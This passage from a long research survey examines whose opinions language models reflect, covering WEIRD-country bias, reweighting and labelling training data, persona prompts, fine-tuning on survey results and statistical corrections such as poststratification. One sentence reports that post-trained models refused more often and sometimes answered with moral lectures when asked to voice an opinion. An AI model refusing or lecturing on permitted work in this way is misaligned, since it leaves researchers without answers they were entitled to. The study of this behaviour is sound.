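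In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) compared five models, all now old. They ranked countries by how closely each model's answers matched theirs, then compared that ranking with a ranking of countries on each WEIRD trait. For democracy, the rank correlation was 0.42 for GPT-3.5 and 0.30 for both BLOOM and Qwen. For being Western, it was 0.28 for GPT-3.5, 0.11 for BLOOM and 0.14 for Qwen. Zhou and colleagues interpret lower correlations as more balanced representation, and note that BLOOM's training text covers 46 languages. But a model that answered at random could also score near zero, so an auditor also needs to know how far the model's answers are from each country's.

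Researchers also disagree about which WEIRD trait matters most. In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025) found that national income was the strongest predictor of GPT-3.5 Instruct's match with 64 populations, but income was among the weaker traits in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues. One study analysed all five traits together and the other analysed them separately. Rich countries also tend to be democratic and well educated, so neither result identifies a cause. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues also found that internet freedom explained part of the link with income. The corpus could account for this, but so could post-training, if the people who rate answers come mainly from countries with a free internet.

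In the 2026 study of moral questions, gpt-4o-mini still matched English-speaking and Western European countries best when prompted in local languages, and it made WEIRD and other countries look more alike than they are. The pattern depended on the topic. The model condemned bribery and tax evasion almost uniformly, but its answers on political violence varied more between countries than people's did.

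Newer models match a country's answers much better when the prompt names the country. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus and Claude Opus 4.8) to state the distribution of answers for 40 countries. They placed the results on a map whose axes run from traditional to secular values and from concern with survival to self-expression. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries' real positions. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so placing every country at the centre would have been more accurate. Naming the country reduced the error to between 0.15 and 0.24.

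The remaining errors did not rise or fall with a country's wealth. Iran had the smallest, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were among the five countries with the largest. On average, the models' answers matched surveys from 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. Versions of this map are well known, so the models may partly be recalling published results instead of inferring a country's values from what its people write.

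### Three views of whom models represent

Lisa Argyle and colleagues argued in 2023 that a model can represent many groups well if the prompt describes them properly, a property they called algorithmic fidelity. The results for named countries support this view. So does *The Culture Within* (2026), which found that countries with similar internal representations in a model tended to have similar answers to the World Values Survey, beyond what geography would explain.

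A second view is that models' answers resemble those of particular groups, such as people in rich Western societies. If so, the same groups should give the answers closest to a model's on most topics.

Julien Boelaert and colleagues argued in 2025 that models match no group consistently, and called this "machine bias". Their study, which *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) describes and reproduces, used four World Values Survey questions, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. It divided respondents into up to 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. The models' predictions for these groups were only slightly better than a random baseline and worse than a simple statistical model using the same characteristics. The groups that were matched best varied by topic and by model.

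The models' answers barely varied between groups. On happiness, the typical distance between two groups was 0.115 in the survey and 0.033 in Mixtral-8x7B's answers. This can explain why the bias shifts. If a model gives nearly the same answer for everyone, it will match whichever groups hold that view. A model that always answers that most people can be trusted and that religion is very important might look Norwegian on the first question and Nigerian on the second, without representing either country.

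Any fixed answer is closest to some population, even if it is far from all of them, so finding the closest one is weak evidence that a model's answers represent that population. This is why Atari and colleagues could find both that GPT was an outlier and that it was closest to the United States.

### Why a matching average is not enough

Suppose half of a country's people live in cities, and 60% of city dwellers and 20% of villagers say most people can be trusted. The national figure is 40%. A model that gives 40% for both groups matches that figure, and so does one that gives 20% for the cities and 60% for the villages. Only a comparison by group would show that the first model misses the difference and the second reverses it.

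da Silva and colleagues therefore score three things separately: how close the model is to each group's answers, whether its groups differ by the right amount, and whether the right groups differ. For the last, they calculate the distance between every pair of groups, once in the survey and once in the model, and correlate the two sets of distances. The overall score is

(accuracy × amount of variation × structure)<sup>1/3</sup>,

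so a model that scores zero on any of the three gets zero overall.

The tests covered older and newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, in 164 combinations of model version, question and answer format. The median accuracy was 0.83 out of 1, but the median structure score was 0.06. Predicting the survey's overall distribution for every group was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of the 164 combinations. That rule benefits from using the survey's own results, but its success shows that a high accuracy score doesn't require any knowledge of the groups.

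Part of the low structure score comes from sampling noise in the survey. The groups averaged about 39 respondents, so the standard error on an evenly split yes-or-no question would be around 8 percentage points. Even a perfect model could not reproduce differences that arose by chance. But the simple statistical model in the original study was subject to the same noise and still did better than the language models.

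Models do better with broad groups that people write about often. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) used Pew questions about the economy to test models on six American groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants. The structure correlations for base models were 0.61 to 0.75. Newspapers regularly compare Democrats with Republicans, but hardly anyone writes about the views of married, employed women with secondary schooling as a group.

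Each of the three views may therefore be right about a different case. Current models can estimate the average views of well-known groups when the prompt names them. The older models' answers leaned towards those of people in WEIRD countries when the prompt named no group. The claim that models match no group fits best for detailed demographic profiles. This is tentative because no study has tested all three cases with the same models and questions.

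### Separating the corpus from post-training

Here too, attributing a model's opinions to its corpus requires testing the base model. In an early comparison of base and post-trained models, Santurkar and colleagues found that the base models' answers were closer to the distribution of American opinion.

*Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models. The researchers gave each model an identity and an attitude towards a group, then asked for an opinion of that group. A third of the prompts specified dislike, and about a third of the base models' answers were negative, compared with 9% of the post-trained models' answers. Post-trained models also refused more often, and some answered with a moral lecture.

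In a second test, the models simulated 1,322 American survey respondents and gave four words to describe each party's supporters. Both the real respondents and the base models used negative words more often for Republicans than for Democrats. Post-training greatly reduced this gap, so an auditor who tested only the post-trained models would have wrongly concluded that the corpus treated the parties about equally. But the post-trained models were closer to the real respondents in how often they mentioned social groups, and Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither base nor post-trained models are always better.

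The answer format affects which type does better. The table gives the average total variation distance from Pew's results for all adults and the six groups in the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues.

| Model | Sampled, base | Sampled, post-trained | Stated, base | Stated, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
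| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were clearly better when the researchers sampled individual answers, and the post-trained models were usually better at stating a distribution. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on stated distributions, had the smallest error, 0.142. Giving each option an equal share would have produced an error of 0.271. The base models' sampled answers were hardly better than that, though they did beat equal shares on another measure that accounts for how far apart the options are on the scale. The Pew data are from 2019, so some of the error may reflect changes in opinion since then.

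Post-training seems to reduce the spread of answers as well as change their content. Jang and colleagues asked OLMo 2 to produce answers in stated proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B. The average distance from the target rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after successive stages of post-training. The task required no knowledge of public opinion, so the increase reflects a growing failure to vary the answers. This failure does less harm where people agree, and *SimBench* (2025) found that post-trained models were generally more accurate than base models on questions with a consensus but less accurate on questions that divided people.

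Post-training is probably not the only cause of low variation, since da Silva and colleagues reproduced much of the machine-bias result for Mixtral using what appears to be its base version.

Discarding invalid answers can introduce a selection effect into comparisons with base models. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports that base models gave far more invalid answers than post-trained ones. If a base model's answers are more likely to break the required format when they express unusual opinions, discarding the invalid ones will make its opinions look more conventional than they are. An auditor can instead let the model answer freely and classify the answers afterwards, as Grief-Albert and colleagues did, though the classification introduces some errors.

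### Flattened groups and outsiders' descriptions

A model can also make the members of a group look too much alike. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that models consistently overestimated how common the main opinion was within a subgroup. Asking a model for the distribution of a group's answers can produce the opposite error. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), models that stated distributions for ideological groups underestimated how much members of the same group agreed, especially among liberals. An auditor therefore has to measure the spread of answers in the format the user will rely on.

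Models can also understate or exaggerate the differences between groups. In the answers Grief-Albert and colleagues sampled, these differences were about 70% of their real size for base models and about twice their real size for post-trained ones. The exaggeration could come from stereotypes or from too little variation in the answers within each group. If 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, a model that always gives each group's most common answer will turn a 20-point gap into a 100-point gap.

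Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson argued in 2025 that models standing in for human participants both misportray and flatten groups. A model can misportray a group by learning how outsiders write about it instead of how its members answer. Retired farmers rarely begin a post about taxes by saying they are retired farmers, while a journalist who interviews one nearly always mentions it. A prompt that asks for a retired farmer's opinion may therefore resemble the journalist's text more than the farmer's. The journalist may also have chosen a farmer with typical or colourful views.

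A researcher can test for this by asking members of a group for their own views, asking outsiders to answer as they think a member would, and comparing both with the model's answers. If 45% of a church's members support legal abortion, outsiders guess 15%, and the model gives 18%, the model has probably learned outsiders' view of the members. The test works only on questions where outsiders are wrong about the group, so the researcher has to collect both sets of human answers before choosing which questions to use.

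## Reweighting and labelling the training data

Someone who controls the training can try to fix a mismatch between model and population by changing the corpus in one of three ways. They can reweight the text, counting some documents more than others so that the mix matches a target. This makes sense when every group has plenty of text, somebody has measured the true proportions, and the model will serve one target population. They can label the text with its date, place or source, which suits a model whose users care about different populations. They can also collect new text, which is necessary if a group hardly appears in the corpus, or if the people who write differ from those who don't in ways that no label records.

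### What a weight costs

The importance weight of a document is its group's share of the target divided by the group's share of the corpus. Suppose villagers wrote 1% of the documents in a corpus, but their share should be 20%. Each of their documents gets a weight of 0.20/0.01 = 20, and every other document gets a weight of 0.80/0.99 ≈ 0.81.

The weighted mix has the right proportions, but a fifth of it now depends on 1% of the documents. Statisticians measure the loss of precision with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted documents that would estimate an average equally well:

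n<sub>eff</sub> = (Σw)² / Σw².

For a million documents, the weights sum to a million and their squares sum to about 4.65 million. The effective sample size, n<sub>eff</sub>, is therefore about 215,000, or 22% of the original. Raising the villagers' share to 5% instead would have kept it at 86%.

Training usually applies a large weight by repeating documents. The number of passes through a group's text is the group's weight times the length of the training run as a fraction of the corpus. The model therefore sees each village document twenty times if the run is as long as the corpus, and about once if it is a twentieth as long. Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) note in *LinMix* that repetition brings diminishing returns beyond a few passes, and that one recent method allows at most four. With more passes, a model increasingly memorises particular documents instead of learning what they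 have in common, and a few villagers who wrote a lot may come to represent all the others. If villagers wrote nothing, the weight is undefined (0.20 divided by zero) and there are no documents to repeat.

Weights also multiply the effect of labelling errors. More than half the pages in the Yiddish corpus described earlier were Hebrew or apparent machine translation, so giving pages labelled "Yiddish" a weight of 20 would mostly have added more Hebrew and machine translation.

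Reporting bias is even harder to correct by reweighting. In the crash counts from 2006, a mention of a car crash would need about 18,000 times the weight of a mention of a plane crash. A developer who achieved this by deleting mentions of plane crashes would keep about 33 of 604,000, and the model would learn almost nothing about plane crashes.

### How developers choose weights

Developers of multilingual models often flatten the differences between languages with a temperature, τ. If p<sub>k</sub> is a language's share of the corpus, its share of training becomes

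p<sub>k</sub><sup>1/τ</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub><sup>1/τ</sup>.

With τ = 1 the shares don't change, and as τ grows they approach equality. With τ = 2, a corpus that is 99% English and 1% Swahili becomes a mix of 91% and 9%. The formula doesn't include the number of speakers. Czech has slightly more pages in Common Crawl than Indonesian, so it would get a slightly larger share at any temperature, although Indonesian has about twenty times as many speakers.

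*Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) describes DSIR, a method that gives each document an importance weight. DSIR counts the words and word pairs in a sample of target text and in the raw corpus, sorting them into 10,000 buckets to save computation. A document's weight is its probability under the target counts divided by its probability under the raw counts, and DSIR samples documents in proportion to their weights. The target was either Wikipedia and books or the text of a particular benchmark. Selecting data with the wrong benchmark as the target lowered scores by 6% on average in the worst pairings.

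DSIR could target a population, given a representative sample of its writing, but it would match only vocabulary. It can also select for features nobody intended. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) points out that the method favours short documents because its score adds up one term per word or word pair, and these terms are negative on average.

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) reweights the training sources without needing a target text. The researchers first trained a small reference model on the existing mix. They then trained a second small model, and at each step raised the weight of the sources on which it did worst relative to the first. They used the average of these weights over the whole run as the mix for a model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how the method changed the weights of some of the 22 sources in the Pile.

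| Source | Original share | New share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 11.2% | 60.6% | 5.4 |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% | 12 |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% | 0.76 |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 10.7% | 0.5% | 0.04 |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.03 |

The large model predicted text from every source better than one trained on the original mix, and its average accuracy on question-answering and similar tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points. By the formula above, these weights leave an effective sample of only about 23%. A low effective sample size is therefore a reason for caution about estimated proportions, but it doesn't mean that the model will be less capable. The weights themselves are weak evidence about the world, since a larger second model gave more weight to a different collection of web pages.

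LinMix, among the newest methods (October 2026), trains hundreds of small models on mixes in which nearly every topic is either absent or at its maximum, then fits a linear regression to estimate how much each topic helps. When Baniecki and colleagues used it to choose a mix for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the best mix put four topics at their maximum: health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content. That mix may well teach common sense, but it doesn't match the proportions in which any population writes about these topics.

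The regression doesn't require a benchmark, though. A developer could instead measure how well each small model predicts a representative sample of people's writing, and use the regression to find the data mix that gives the best predictions. No one seems to have published a study that does this.

### Mixtures meant to be more inclusive

A few projects focus on under-represented languages. *XDoGE* (Lacunza, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues, 2025) weighted English and five languages of the Iberian peninsula by how much learning each one helped with learning the others, and set a minimum for each so that none dropped out of the mix. In one run, Galician rose from 0.19% of the text to 13%, about 68 times its original share. When small models were trained from scratch on such mixes, the Galician text was repeated up to 450 times.

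The gains were small and uneven. At 900 million parameters, the comparison models, which gave all six languages equal weight, did slightly better on average than the reweighted ones. Further training of an existing model with two billion parameters worked better, raising its average score from 44.95 to 45.19, with Basque up 1.5 points and Portuguese down 1.1. These tests measure skill in a language, so they can't show whether the model's Galician answers resemble the opinions of Galicians.

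*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) trained models further on Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish text, then tested how accurately they simulated answers to questions about values from people in countries where those languages are spoken. Accuracy rose by about 1.6% on average, but on some questions it stayed the same or fell. All the Arabic-speaking countries shared one corpus, which may have suited some of them better than others.

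In simulations, *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found that reweighting data to make predictions fairer could shift errors onto a small group in which the predicted outcome was more common, without visibly changing overall accuracy. Developers should therefore compare each group's errors before and after reweighting.

### Training with labels

Metadata conditioning leaves the mix alone and tells the model where each document comes from. It goes back at least to CTRL, a 2019 model whose developers put a "control code", such as the source, in front of each training document so that users could later request that kind of text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, call their version MeCo. It works as follows:

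1. Put a label in front of each document, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org".
2. Train the model to predict the document, ignoring its errors on the label.
3. Leave out the labels for the last 10% of training, so that the model also works without them.
4. To steer the finished model, begin the prompt with a label.

Without a source label, a model averages over all the sources a prompt might have come from, roughly in proportion to their shares of the corpus. Labels let a user choose one source, or combine several in other proportions, while the model still learns from the whole corpus. The weights can therefore be chosen later, once the target population is known.

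In MeCo's main test, a model with 1.6 billion parameters matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. The MeCo model scored 61% on common-sense questions when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, 54% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 55% with no address. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made toxic text less common. Replacing the addresses used as training labels with random strings gave the same average score, so the general benefit apparently came from marking which documents belonged together.

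Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce MeCo's result with their own data and tests, but they did find a benefit from full web addresses. Their model trained with these addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but only when prompts included five worked examples. Labels for topic and format did not speed up training but helped steer the output. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that detailed topic labels and finely graded quality scores also helped, while coarse ones did not. Combining web addresses with quality scores brought no lasting gain.

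Training with labels can also make a model perform worse when the user omits them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on artificial languages, with labels showing which grammar produced each text. Given the first five tokens of a text and no label, a model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, while a model trained with the most detailed labels never did. Given fifty tokens, both succeeded about 83% of the time. The labelled model had evidently not learned to identify a grammar from a short opening, because the label had often provided that information in training.

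Survey questions are also short prompts. The problem is milder in real language than in these grammars, and Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi saw no such collapse, but an auditor should still test a labelled model with and without its labels.

### Whether a label changes facts and opinions

A label that changed only spelling and tone would be weak evidence about people. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether labels change more than that, using English-language news from countries including Kenya, India, Jamaica and Ireland. They trained pairs of models on the same 41.9 billion tokens. One model in each pair received every article with its web address, country and continent, and the other received only the article.

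They then asked both models 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and named the country in the prompt. The table shows how often changing the country shifted a model's preference to the right answer in both directions.

| Parameters | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion | 21.4% | 24.1% |

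Training with labels does affect facts, but by much less than naming the country in the prompt or using a larger model.

The evidence on opinions is weaker. The larger labelled model scored 8.4 points higher on GlobalOpinionQA, the set of international survey questions mentioned earlier, and 5.1 points higher on a test of social norms, but no better on a benchmark built from the World Values Survey. The model it was compared with had no label in training or in the prompt, so the gains may come partly from the labels in the prompt. However, adding the same labels to the prompts of ordinary models usually changed their GlobalOpinionQA scores by less than a point, which suggests that training with labels did contribute.

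Developers now use the method at a much larger scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a released model trained with labels for content type, language, domain and source, mainly to make training more efficient. It is an open question whether those labels steer the opinions expressed in its output.

Dates are an obvious label to add. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 model trained with timestamps. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that publication dates could help a model answer questions such as who is president. For historical questions, the label would have to record when the author wrote the text, not when the events happened.

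### Which Kenyans a label finds

A label corrects for selection only if it captures whatever caused the selection. This is the recoverability condition from earlier, with the label included in X.

A label such as "Kenya" rarely directs a model to the views of Kenyans as a whole. In MAPLE's corpus, the label marks English-language news articles from Kenya, so it directs the model to what journalists there write. In a web corpus, it would mostly mark text by Kenyans who post in English. Suppose they are a fifth of the population and 70% of them support a policy, compared with 40% of everyone else. National support is then 46%, but a model that has learned the label perfectly will estimate 70%. Adding labels for language and for town or village would help only to the extent that Swahili speakers and villagers also post, and that those who post agree with those who don't.

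Labels for personal traits have the same weakness. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) evaluates OpinionGPT, which has a separately trained component for each of eleven groups. Its developers took training data from forums such as r/AskAGerman, where people ask Germans questions. The component labelled "German" therefore learned from Germans who use Reddit and choose to answer questions about their country.

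Labels can't replace missing text either. Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on news from three continents and tested them on news from a fourth. Leaving out any continent made the models worse at predicting its news, with or without labels.

### Collecting what is missing

New text will have the same gaps unless it comes from a different selection process. People paid to describe an ordinary evening, whether or not anything notable happened, would mention suppers that otherwise go unrecorded, much as caption writers given new instructions mentioned what was absent from a photograph. Records of behaviour are a better source than text for what people actually do.

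Recruiting a balanced sample is difficult even with funding and a plan. For the Community Alignment dataset, in which people in five countries compared chatbot answers, researchers gave a recruitment company target proportions for each country. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the sample still deviated significantly from the targets. The researchers ran a second wave of recruitment aimed at the groups they had missed, then selected balanced subsets from the resulting data.

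Raising villagers' share of a trillion-token corpus from 1% to 20% without repeating or discarding anything would also take about 240 billion tokens of new village writing. Collecting a few thousand accounts from a random sample of villagers is more realistic. These would add almost nothing to the corpus by volume, but they could show how far the villagers already in it differ from other villagers. A developer needs to know that before giving the existing village documents a weight of 20.

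## Adjusting a model's answers to a target population

Most people who use a model cannot change its training data. They can still choose which groups to ask it about, how much each group's answer counts, and which real data to check it against. The work goes in this order:

1. Define the target population and the date, such as everyone eligible to vote in a country this month.
2. Get the model's answer for each group in that population.
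3. Weight the groups by their real sizes.
4. Compare the model's predictions with the answers of a sample of real people, and correct for the difference.
5. Report the uncertainty that remains.

### Describing respondents in the prompt

The usual way to get a model's answers by group is to describe a respondent in the prompt. Argyle and colleagues popularized this in 2023. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* recounts that they gave GPT-3 a first-person backstory for each participant in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. The model predicted that person's vote or listed words describing political groups. The simulated answers resembled the real ones within broad groups such as races and parties.

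Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) tested the method more stringently in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*. They gave GPT-3.5 the age, race, income, party and other details of 7,530 ANES participants and asked it how warmly each one felt towards groups such as liberals and Muslims, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answers were close to the real ones, but the answers varied too little, and the relationships between traits and feelings were often wrong. In regressions of feelings on traits, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the human data, and about a third of the ones that differed had the opposite sign.

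Such errors can ruin a study planned using simulated answers. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting that hostility between the parties has grown since 2012. The researcher would calculate a required sample of 129 people from the human data, but only 16 from the simulated data.

The results also changed over time. Bisbee and colleagues ran the same prompt in April, June and July 2023, and OpenAI updated the model between the last two runs. Based on a fitted line, answers that were 20 in April averaged about 23 in June and 34 in July. Anyone who publishes simulated answers should record the model version and the date.

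More detail in the profile does not always help. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* tested this with GPT-4 and three Llama models. The researchers asked about abortion with no profile, then added sex, race, education and religion one at a time, and weighted the answers by the groups' real sizes. In a real survey, dividing the respondents into finer groups does not change the totals. With up to three traits, GPT-4's most common answer was that abortion should always be a personal choice, which about half of the ANES participants also chose. Once the profiles included religion, its most common answer was that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. A user can check for this problem by asking the same question with profiles at two levels of detail and comparing the combined results.

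Newer tests have found similar problems. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas, 2026) scored how well simulated answers preserved the relationships between survey questions. The best language model scored 0.81, a simple statistical model fitted to other respondents' answers scored 0.82, and real answers from the people being simulated scored 0.89. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an unpublished 2010 experiment on instant noodle purchases in Korea, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. The models roughly reproduced how purchases changed between conditions. But for the number of packs bought, a rule that ignored the conditions and always predicted the overall distribution came closer to the human distribution than any model did.

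The best model also depends on the use. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) tested four language models. Claude had the smallest errors for individual respondents, but other models sometimes matched the spread of answers better.

For a population that surveys rarely reach, a user can put a researched description in the prompt instead of a list of traits. González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja did this for six small-scale societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania, in *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*. They collected web pages about each society, had a model condense them into a cultural profile, and had a second model play economic games as a member of that society. The second model's choices qualitatively resembled people's where data existed, but the researchers acknowledge that it may have seen those data in training. Each profile describes a single representative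 member, so it doesn't show how much members differ.

### Training a model on survey results

A user with access to an open model's weights can also train it further on real survey results. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built a dataset called SubPOP for this purpose. Its training part has 3,229 questions from Pew surveys, with the distribution of answers in each of 22 American groups. The training minimises

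L(θ) = E<sub>q,g</sub>[D<sub>KL</sub>(p<sub>H</sub>(· | q, g) ‖ p<sub>θ</sub>(· | q, g))],

the average KL divergence between the human distribution p<sub>H</sub> and the model's distribution p<sub>θ</sub> over questions q and groups g. The model is thus rewarded for matching the whole distribution, including minority answers.

The researchers tested the models on Pew questions about other topics and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different organisation runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale for the two distributions to match.

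| Base model | Pew, prompted | Pew, fine-tuned | GSS, prompted | GSS, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Giving every option an equal share would have produced errors of 0.178 and 0.208, so the smallest model had gained almost nothing from the profiles before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning cut the errors by 32% to 42%, but they were still about three times as large as the error from redrawing the human sample (0.031 for Pew and 0.033 for the GSS).

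The gains were nearly as large for groups that were not in the training data, such as particular age bands. More survey data would probably help, though with diminishing returns. Training on a quarter of the dataset produced about three quarters of the improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral would need 25 times as much data to reach an error of 0.07. They did not test combinations of traits, such as young graduates in rural areas, or changes in opinion over time, though pollsters need both.

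### Weighting the groups

Once the model has given an answer for each group, the user can weight each answer by the group's share of the population. This is poststratification, the method used in the audit of AI-written web pages.

Suppose a model estimates that 60% of graduates and 40% of other adults support a policy. If graduates wrote 80% of the relevant text, weighting the estimates by each group's share of the text gives 0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 40% = 56%. But graduates are only 35% of the population, so the correct weights are the population shares, which give 0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 40% = 47%, less than a majority.

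The 47% estimate is correct only if the model's answer for each group is correct. As with the label for Kenya, the answer to a prompt about graduates mostly reflects the graduates who post. If those who post are a fifth of all graduates, and only 45% of the other graduates support the policy, then support is 48% among graduates and about 43% nationally, even if the model's figure for non-graduates is correct. A researcher could not detect this error from the model's answers or the census.

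Weighting can make an estimate worse. If the true figures were 75% for graduates and 50% for others, national support would be 59%. The unweighted estimate of 56% would be 3 points too low and the weighted estimate of 47% would be 12 points too low, because the excess of graduates had offset most of the model's underestimate for both groups.

The standard response is to divide people into smaller groups, by age, region, past vote and so on, until the people in each group who post resemble those who don't. But models are worse at detailed profiles than at broad, familiar groups. The census may also omit the most useful traits. Bisbee and colleagues found that leaving out party and ideology greatly increased GPT-3.5's errors about politically charged groups, and a census does not normally record either.

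### Correcting a sample of real posts

The strongest case of correcting selected online text uses the language model to classify real people instead of simulating their answers. Cerina and Duch (2025), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, had GPT-3.5 read people's posts and fill in a survey form about each author. The model could mislabel people, but the opinions came from the account holders.

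Cerina and Duch collected about three million tweets in which 492,539 users mentioned Trump or Biden before the 2020 US election. They gave GPT-3.5 the profiles and ten latest tweets of 4,459 of these users and had it label each user's state, sex, age, ethnicity, income, education, 2016 vote and 2020 voting intention. Its labels agreed moderately with those of crowd workers, except on education, where agreement was no more common than disagreement. The largest discrepancy was in income, where they estimated that replacing a human labeller with the model would move 590 of every 1,000 users into the top bracket.

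The next step was multilevel regression with poststratification (MrP). The researchers divided the population into 117,844 cells, each defined by a combination of traits. One cell might be Black men in Alabama aged 55 to 64 without a degree, in a certain income bracket, who voted Republican in 2016. Most cells had no one in the sample, so the multilevel regression estimated an effect for each trait and pulled estimates based on few people towards those for similar groups. It also used state data such as past election results. The researchers then weighted each cell's predicted vote by the cell's size, which came mainly from the American Community Survey (ACS), a very large government survey.

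MrP still fails if a person's vote affects whether they post. Cerina and Duch therefore added a correction term to the regression for each candidate:

log[(n<sub>1</sub> / N<sub>1</sub>) / (n<sub>0</sub> / N<sub>0</sub>)],

where n<sub>1</sub> is the number of the candidate's supporters in the sample, N<sub>1</sub> is the number in the population, and n<sub>0</sub> and N<sub>0</sub> are the same counts for everyone else. If half of the population but two thirds of the sample supports Biden, his supporters were twice as likely to be sampled, and the term equals log 2. Including it when fitting the model and leaving it out when predicting halves the odds of a Biden vote in every cell. This is the ratio of report rates again, on a logarithmic scale. In simulations with severe selection, the correction reduced the average bias from about 9 percentage points to 1.5, compared with a random sample.

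The correction requires the true level of support, which is normally what a poll is used to measure. Cerina and Duch took it from the national averages of FiveThirtyEight, a polling aggregator, so their method estimates how the states differ but takes the national figure as given. The method also assumes that the ratio is roughly the same everywhere. If Twitter attracted Democrats more strongly in Texas than in Ohio, a single correction would leave errors in both states.

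The table compares estimates of the margin between the two main parties in each state. The typical error is the root mean squared error in percentage points. The last column gives the share of states where the 90% interval contained the result.

| Source | Typical error | Average lean | States within 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, labelled by GPT-3.5 from ten tweets | 6 | 5 towards Democrats | 65% |
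| Twitter, labelled by GPT-3.5 from five tweets | 10 | 9 towards Democrats | 14% |
| Twitter, labelled by crowd workers | 11 | 9 towards Democrats | 47% |
| ANES, with the same corrections | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| ANES, uncorrected | 17 | 8 towards Democrats | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | 5 | 4 towards Democrats | 88% |

Getting within a point of FiveThirtyEight's accuracy from such a skewed source, for about a cent per user, is impressive. But state results were easy to predict in 2020. Adding the actual national swing to each state's 2016 result gives a typical error of 3 points. Nobody knew that swing before the election, but the small error shows how much of the accuracy can come from past results. Predicting which states moved more than others is a harder test. The ten-tweet poll explained 22% of that variation for Democrats and somewhat over 40% for Republicans, while FiveThirtyEight's estimates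 explained about 60% for each party.

The five-tweet sample had almost seven times as many users (30,154) but did worse. Cerina and Duch attribute this mainly to poorer labels. The extra users narrowed its intervals without removing the bias, so few of them contained the result.

GPT-3.5's training data also ran to September 2021, so it could have included the election result. Cerina and Duch think this had little effect because the model labelled each user separately, without information about the rest of the sample. A companion project provides better evidence because it ran five polls during the 2024 campaign, before the outcome was known. Cerina and Duch report that its errors were comparable to those of the best polls.

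The method needs a subject that people post about, profiles that reveal the posters' traits, a detailed breakdown of the population, and an outside figure for the overall level of opinion. Cerina and Duch expect it to fail on taboo subjects and on mundane ones, such as which eggs people buy. It would presumably also fail on the subject of family suppers.

### Combining predictions with a small survey

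If no outside figure exists, a user can survey a small sample of people and use the model to make the result more precise. This is called prediction-powered inference. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give the formula for an average as

estimate = (1/N) Σ<sub>j</sub> f(X̃<sub>j</sub>) + (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> [Y<sub>i</sub> − f(X<sub>i</sub>)].

The first term is the model's average prediction f for N people in a large file, such as a census, that records their traits X̃ but not their opinions. The second is the model's average error on n people who took the survey, where Y is a person's real answer.

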